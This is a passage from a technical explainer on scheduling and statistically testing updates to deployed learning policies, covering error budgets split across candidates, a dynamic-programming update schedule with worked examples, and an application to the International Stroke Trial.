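A confidence sequence lets a system check one fixed candidate any number of times. If the website checks the same candidate's bound after every user for a year, the chance of wrongly approving it is at most 0.05, even after a million checks.

Now suppose the site replaces its candidate every two weeks and starts a new confidence sequence each time, with δ = 0.05. After 20 candidates, the lifetime guarantee is empty, just as it was after 20 ordinary tests. The site checks no more often than before, but each new candidate brings another chance, of up to 5%, of approving an unsafe policy.

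The solution is again to divide Δ, this time among the candidates, so k in effect counts candidates instead of looks. With 20 candidates, each gets 0.0025. In the earlier example with 12,800 trajectories, ℓ rises from 7.9 to 10.9, so each candidate needs about 38% more data.

Molitor applied this to an experiment on reducing misinformation among 15,292 social media users in Kenya and Nigeria. The experiment compared eight policies, each of which gave everyone the same treatment, such as a short video course or a reminder to think about accuracy. Each policy got an eighth of the error budget, however often the analyst checked the results. The bounds ruled out two policies after about 1,000 users and three more by about 13,000. Any of the other three could still have been the best when the experiment ended. This works because the analyst fixed the list of eight in advance, and a policy added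 halfway through would have needed its own share of the budget.

If the site chose a new candidate without using the test data, it can test the candidate on all the test trajectories it has kept from the current running policy. Otherwise, the sceptic must start again with 1 unit and bet only on trajectories that arrive after the choice. In that case, the site can use all its earlier data to choose the candidate.

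Dejavu keeps its old test data, so it fixes the shares before it collects any trajectories from a newly deployed policy. With a total budget of 0.075, the first candidate gets 0.0188, the second 0.0094 and the third 0.0031. If the first candidate passes, its 0.0188 goes to the next group of tests, but the 0.0188 reserved for its possible successors is lost.

Even a small revision counts as a new candidate, but the union bound overstates the chance of an error when similar candidates share test data. Suppose two unsafe candidates each have a 5% chance of wrongly passing, and their measured averages are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.95. The chance that at least one passes is then about 6.3%, while the union bound allows for 10%. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) develops corrections that account for such correlations.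 A company that retrains its policy slightly every week could save much of its error budget with these corrections, while one that tries very different policies would gain little.

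## How should updates be scheduled over a fixed horizon?

Zhou and colleagues fix the dates of all updates before any of the later candidate policies exist. On each date, the newest candidate replaces the running policy without a safety test, whereas most of the methods so far gather evidence about a candidate before letting it run. The protection comes from the timing, because after a longer wait the new candidate has learned from more data and is less likely to be worse than the old one.

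Part of the motivation is that US regulators let makers of AI-based medical devices specify in advance how they will develop and evaluate later modifications. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) also optimises when to update, but it weighs the cost of retraining against the cost of the model's mistakes and sets no limit on harmful updates.

### The planning problem

The system runs for T periods, and in each one a learning algorithm trains a new candidate policy on all the data so far. An update is harmful if the new policy performs worse than the one it replaces. Zhou and colleagues look for the schedule with the highest average performance among those whose expected number of harmful updates is at most ε. This makes ε a lifetime budget as well, by the counting argument given earlier.

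They assume that candidates improve on average, although a particular candidate may be worse than an earlier one, so an update should always use the newest candidate. If a schedule went from candidate 5 back to candidate 3 and later to candidate 8, staying with candidate 5 until the switch to 8 would keep expected performance at least as high. It would not increase the risk either, since candidate 8 can be worse than candidate 5 only if 3 is worse than 5 or 8 is worse than 3. The planner therefore only has to choose the update dates.

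Past learning runs supply two numbers for every possible pair of consecutive update dates, i and j:

- The reward is (j − i) times the average performance of candidate i, which runs from period i until period j.
- The risk is the share of past runs in which candidate j performed worse than candidate i.

A schedule's average performance is the sum of its rewards divided by T, and its expected number of harmful updates is the sum of its risks, even if the failures are not independent.

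### A four-period example

Suppose T is 4 and the average performances of candidates 1 to 4 in past runs were 0.40, 0.50, 0.56 and 0.60. The risks were as follows:

| Running policy | Update in period 2 | Update in period 3 | Update in period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Candidate 2 | – | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Candidate 3 | – | – | 0.15 |

With a budget of 0.15, the algorithm works forward through the periods. For each possible update date, it records the highest total performance that a schedule can earn before that date, and the risk this takes:

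1. For an update in period 2, candidate 1 has run for one period. The total is 0.40 and the risk is 0.08.
2. For an update in period 3, candidate 1 can run for both earlier periods, which earns 0.80 at a risk of 0.03. Switching to candidate 2 on the way would earn 0.90, but the risk of 0.20 is over the budget.
3. For an update in period 4, running candidate 1 throughout earns 1.20 at a risk of 0.01. Going through candidate 2 earns 0.40 + 2 × 0.50 = 1.40 at a risk of 0.13. Going through candidate 3 earns 1.36, but its risk of 0.18 is too high.
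4. The last policy runs to the end at no further risk. The best totals are 1.60 with no update, 1.90 if the last update is in period 2, 1.92 if it is in period 3, and 2.00 if it is in period 4.

The best schedule therefore updates in periods 2 and 4, for an average performance of 0.50. With a budget of 0.10, the best schedule updates once, in period 3, for an average of 0.48. The larger budget adds an update and moves the first one earlier. Zhou and colleagues saw the same pattern in their experiments.

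This method is called *dynamic programming*. It saves work because the best way to reach period 4 within a given budget does not depend on what happens afterwards. Sixty periods allow about 6 × 10¹⁷ schedules, but the algorithm needs only on the order of 60² steps for each unit of budget. It rounds risks up and the budget down to whole units, so rounding can exclude a schedule that just fits but never admits one that exceeds the estimated budget.

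### How long should each policy run?

To find out how the best schedule depends on the learning process, Zhou and colleagues model performance as a random walk with an upward drift. In each period, the newest candidate's performance changes by μ/T on average, with a standard deviation of σ/T. After h periods, the average improvement is h times as large, but the standard deviation is only √h times as large. The probability that an update after h periods is harmful is therefore

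Φ(−√h × μ/σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The ratio μ/σ is the *signal-to-noise ratio* of improvement. If it is 0.5, an update after one period is harmful 31% of the time, one after 4 periods 16%, and one after 16 periods 2.3%.

If μ and σ stay constant, the company makes about T/h updates, all with the same risk. It uses up the budget exactly when

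(T/h) × Φ(−√h × μ/σ) = ε

The next table gives the solutions for T = 1,000 and μ/σ = 0.5. The last column compares the schedule with one that updates every period, and gives the average loss as a share of the total improvement over the 1,000 periods.

| Budget (ε) | Periods between updates (h) | Updates | Risk per update | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21 | 47 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.05 | 34 | 29 | 0.17% | 1.7% |
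| 0.005 | 49 | 21 | 0.024% | 2.4% |
| 0.0005 | 64 | 16 | 0.003% | 3.1% |

Each tenfold cut in the budget adds only about 13 to 15 periods to the wait. The reason is that the normal probability shrinks roughly like exp(−hμ²/2σ²), so a small increase in h greatly reduces the risk. Setting T times this exponential equal to ε gives

h ≈ 2 ln(T/ε) / (μ/σ)²

The wait is inversely proportional to the square of the signal-to-noise ratio. Zhou and colleagues prove that the best schedule has on the order of T/log(T/ε) updates and an average loss on the order of log(T/ε)/T.

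These formulas describe growth rates and predict actual dates poorly. For ε = 0.05, the approximation gives 79 periods, more than twice the exact answer of 34. A correction term in the theorem brings it down to 52. The inverse-square rule is also approximate. Doubling the signal-to-noise ratio to 1 shortens the wait from 34 periods to 11, and halving it to 0.25 lengthens the wait to about 105. An exact inverse-square rule would give 9 and 137. Longer waits mean fewer updates, and each can use more of the budget.

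The best wait between updates depends on T and ε only through their ratio. It is 49 periods for a run of 10,000 periods with a budget of 0.05, the same as for a run of 1,000 periods with a budget of 0.005. Over the 10,000 periods, the company makes about 205 updates and loses only 0.24% of the improvement. This assumes the same signal-to-noise ratio per period as before. If the company instead divided the same length of time into ten times as many periods, the signal-to-noise ratio per period would fall by a factor of √10, and the best wait in days would not change.

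When the speed of learning changes during a run, the best schedule divides the risk budget unevenly. If improvement is half as fast in the second half and the noise is the same, updates in that half should come about a quarter as often, and each should carry about eight times the risk. Making an update safer requires a much longer wait when learning is slow, so the company does better to use less of the risk budget while learning is fast.

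### What the experiments found

Zhou and colleagues first simulated the random walk itself, with T = 512, ε = 0.35 and 2,500 combinations of μ and σ. Across these combinations, the simple formulas' values for the number of updates, the risk per update and the wait had correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 with those in the algorithm's schedules. Highly correlated values can still differ in size. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, the simple formula gives a wait of about 15 periods, while solving the equation for the constant case gives about 7.

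The second experiment used an actual learning algorithm that decides which of two treatments suits each simulated person. The researchers generated 400 runs of 300 people and kept a candidate after every five people, so T was 60. They varied the learning rate and the noise to create three settings, with signal-to-noise ratios of about 0.05, 0.11 and 0.28 early in the run. They compared three simpler rules:

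- *Periodic* updates at a constant interval, using the best interval that fits the budget.
- *Equal risk* chooses its dates freely but gives every update the same maximum share of the budget.
- *Earliest safe* deploys the next candidate whose estimated risk is below a threshold.

The full method was at least as good as all three simpler rules at every budget. This was almost guaranteed, because the dynamic program searches all schedules, including the ones those rules produce, and the researchers scored every schedule on the same estimates they used to choose it. In the clearest setting, with a budget of 0.01, the full method gained 82% of what updating at every checkpoint would gain, while periodic updating gained 53%. Its largest lead at any budget was 39 percentage points over periodic updating, 23 over earliest safe and 6 over equal risk. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from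 choosing the dates freely, and little from dividing the risk unevenly.

No update was worthwhile until the budget reached 0.203 in the noisiest setting and 0.030 in the middle one. In the clearest setting, the algorithm found an update that was harmful in none of the 400 runs. Updating at every checkpoint would have made about 25 to 28 of the 59 updates harmful.

The lowest risks are smaller than the random-walk model predicts. If the early signal-to-noise ratio had lasted throughout the run, even the longest possible wait would have left a risk of 35% in the noisiest setting and 19% in the middle one. The errors of successive policies probably cancel in part, because later policies keep learning from the same data. This doesn't affect the dynamic program, which uses measured risks instead of the model.

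#### The stroke trial

Zhou and colleagues also used the International Stroke Trial, which randomly assigned patients with acute stroke to aspirin or no aspirin. Sandercock, Niewada and Członkowska (2011), in *The International Stroke Trial database*, published the records of its 19,435 patients, with 99% complete follow-up. Zhou and colleagues trained policies that decide who should get aspirin, aiming to leave more patients alive and independent after six months. They set aside 3,857 patients for evaluation and resampled the rest to create 500 artificial learning runs. Each run had 46 candidate policies, trained on between 4,000 and 15,250 records.

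On these data, no update was worthwhile until the safety budget reached 0.432, which allows an update a 43% chance of making the policy worse. Updating at every checkpoint would have been harmful half the time, so with any ordinary safety budget the best schedule is never to update.

That is probably the right answer here. *Machine learning methods for estimating personalized treatment effects* (Chen, Aebersold and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 methods of predicting which patients in this trial benefit from aspirin. None worked reliably on new patients. One of the simplest, based on logistic regression, ranked pairs of patients by benefit correctly 54% of the time on training data and 50% on test data, which is no better than chance. If there is almost nothing to learn about individual patients, more data will not produce better policies.

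Measurement error may also have raised the estimated risks. Aspirin reduces the share of patients left dead or dependent by about 1.3 percentage points. If two policies disagree about a tenth of the patients, the difference in their measured performance has a standard error of roughly half a percentage point, so the evaluation sample can easily rank them in the wrong order.

The schedule also compares candidates only with each other. Chen and colleagues warn that withholding aspirin from patients a model predicts it will harm could produce worse outcomes than treating everyone. A schedule with no harmful updates can still start from such a policy, because the first candidate runs untested and uses none of the budget.

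### When improvement slows down

The theorems require improvement to stay above a positive minimum throughout the run, but most learning slows down as a policy approaches the best available one. The waits between updates then have to grow, so the number of updates can be far below T/log(T/ε).

Waiting for more data doesn't always reduce risk as quickly as the normal formula implies. As an extreme case, suppose a policy has a single parameter, the algorithm estimates it by averaging normally distributed observations, and performance falls with the square of the error. A candidate with four times as much data as the running policy is then worse 27% of the time. Even with a hundred times as much data, it is worse 6.3% of the time, because the old estimate may have been very close to the truth by luck. A budget of 0.05 would allow a single update only after the data had grown about 160-fold.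 With many parameters, such luck tends to average out. Zhou and colleagues leave these non-normal risks to later work.

The assumption that expected performance never falls with more data is usually reasonable but not always true. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) measured how the accuracy of standard classification methods changes with training set size on 265 datasets. About 14% of the curves either got significantly worse at some point or failed to show steadily diminishing returns. The share was 1.5% for decision trees and 28% for a simple neural network. Only a fall in performance violates the assumption, so the relevant share is smaller. If past runs show such a fall, the dynamic program can schedule updates around it, but it does not include the option of returning to an older candidate.

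The random-walk model also assumes that a policy's expected improvement depends only on the date, not on how well learning has gone so far. Zhou and colleagues cite Lattimore's *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026) as a precedent for this kind of model, but its drift depends on the current policy. With more than two actions, the probability of the best action can even fall, on average, relative to that of a worse action that is currently more likely. If the learning rate is too high, the algorithm can settle almost at random on one of two similar actions and then correct a wrong choice very slowly. An unlucky run therefore improves much more slowly than a lucky one at the same date. Lattimore also believes, but does not prove, that the continuous model closely matches the real algorithm.

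### Can the estimated risks support a guarantee?

The limit on harmful updates holds only if the estimated risks are correct. An update that was never harmful in 400 past runs may still have a true risk of up to 0.7%, at 95% confidence. With 60 periods, the algorithm also chooses among 1,770 possible updates and tends to pick those whose risk it has underestimated by chance.

Zhou and colleagues therefore describe a certified version. It replaces each observed share x by a higher figure,

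x + √(2ax) + 4a

where a is roughly a logarithm divided by the number of past runs. With probability at least 1 − δ, all these figures are at least as high as the true risks. The chance of any harmful update is then at most ε + δ.

This correction is large. For 400 runs, 60 periods and δ = 0.05, a is 0.028, so even an update that never failed counts as an 11% risk, and a risk budget of 0.05 would allow no updates. Ten updates would need about 9,000 past runs with no failures. An exact binomial calculation would be less strict. It would count an update with no failures in 400 runs as a 2.6% risk, and ten updates would need about 2,100 runs.

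The past runs must also be independent and come from the same population as the future run. The researchers point out that resampled versions of one dataset do not qualify, so the stroke experiment could not produce a certificate. Errors in measuring performance make certification harder still, because the certified version treats an update as harmful unless its measured gain exceeds twice the possible error. For 500 runs evaluated on 3,857 patients, the paper's formula for scores between 0 and 1 would require a gain of more than 8 percentage points, about six times the average benefit of aspirin.

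Collecting enough past runs takes a lot of data. The simulated experiment used data on 120,000 people to plan a run of 300. A company with that much data could train a better policy on it instead. The method makes more sense where similar learning runs happen many times, for example at hundreds of hospitals, or where a good simulator exists.

### How does this compare with Daedalus?

Daedalus tests every candidate on held-out data, so its error limit holds however bad the candidate is. A fixed schedule deploys the newest policy even if a software fault has ruined it, and past runs reveal the risk of such faults only if the faults occurred in them. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) goes further than Daedalus. It validates every proposed update in simulated studies, gives each attempt a share of a lifetime budget whether or not it passes, and keeps its guarantee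 even if someone designs the updates to cause harm. Later attempts get smaller shares and so need more studies, but an update that never adds to the number of rejections needs only 4,050 simulated studies per scenario at the thousandth attempt, compared with 1,414 at the first.

A company could combine the two approaches by scheduling updates in advance and testing each candidate on new data before it runs. If a candidate has a 2% chance of being worse than the running policy, and the test passes a worse policy at most 5% of the time, the chance of a harmful update is at most 0.1%. In the example with 1,000 periods and a budget of 0.05, the wait could fall from 34 periods to about 18 if good candidates nearly always pass. The company would have to set aside data for the tests, but it would have some protection if its estimates from past runs were wrong.

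Zhou and colleagues also assume that the choice of running policy doesn't affect the data used to train later candidates. Daedalus uses importance weights, so it doesn't need this assumption. The assumption holds for the stroke trial, which assigned aspirin at random, but not for the advertising website, where a schedule that ignores the better data from better policies will tend to update too late. The estimated risks may also be wrong if the past runs followed a different schedule.

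Neither method's guarantee covers a changing population. For instance, none of the patients in the stroke trial received clot-dissolving drugs, so its records may provide little information about patients who do.

After 29 tests at δ = 0.05, Daedalus has no lifetime guarantee, even against a fixed floor. The schedule in the example makes 29 updates, each measured against the policy it replaces, with a total risk of 0.05. But that risk budget covers only the planned horizon. A company that started a new plan with a fresh budget every 1,000 periods would have a total budget of 0.5 after ten plans. In 2019, Feng and colleagues made a similar compromise for medical software by limiting the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window, so that old tests eventually stopped counting against the budget. Unlike Zhou and colleagues, they tested every modification and compared it with all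 previously approved versions.

A limit on the number of harmful updates does not limit the loss from each one. This matters little under the random-walk model, because with 34 periods between updates, a harmful update loses on average only as much performance as the system normally gains in three or four periods. But a corrupted data feed or a programming error could cause a far larger loss, which would still count as only one harmful update against the budget.
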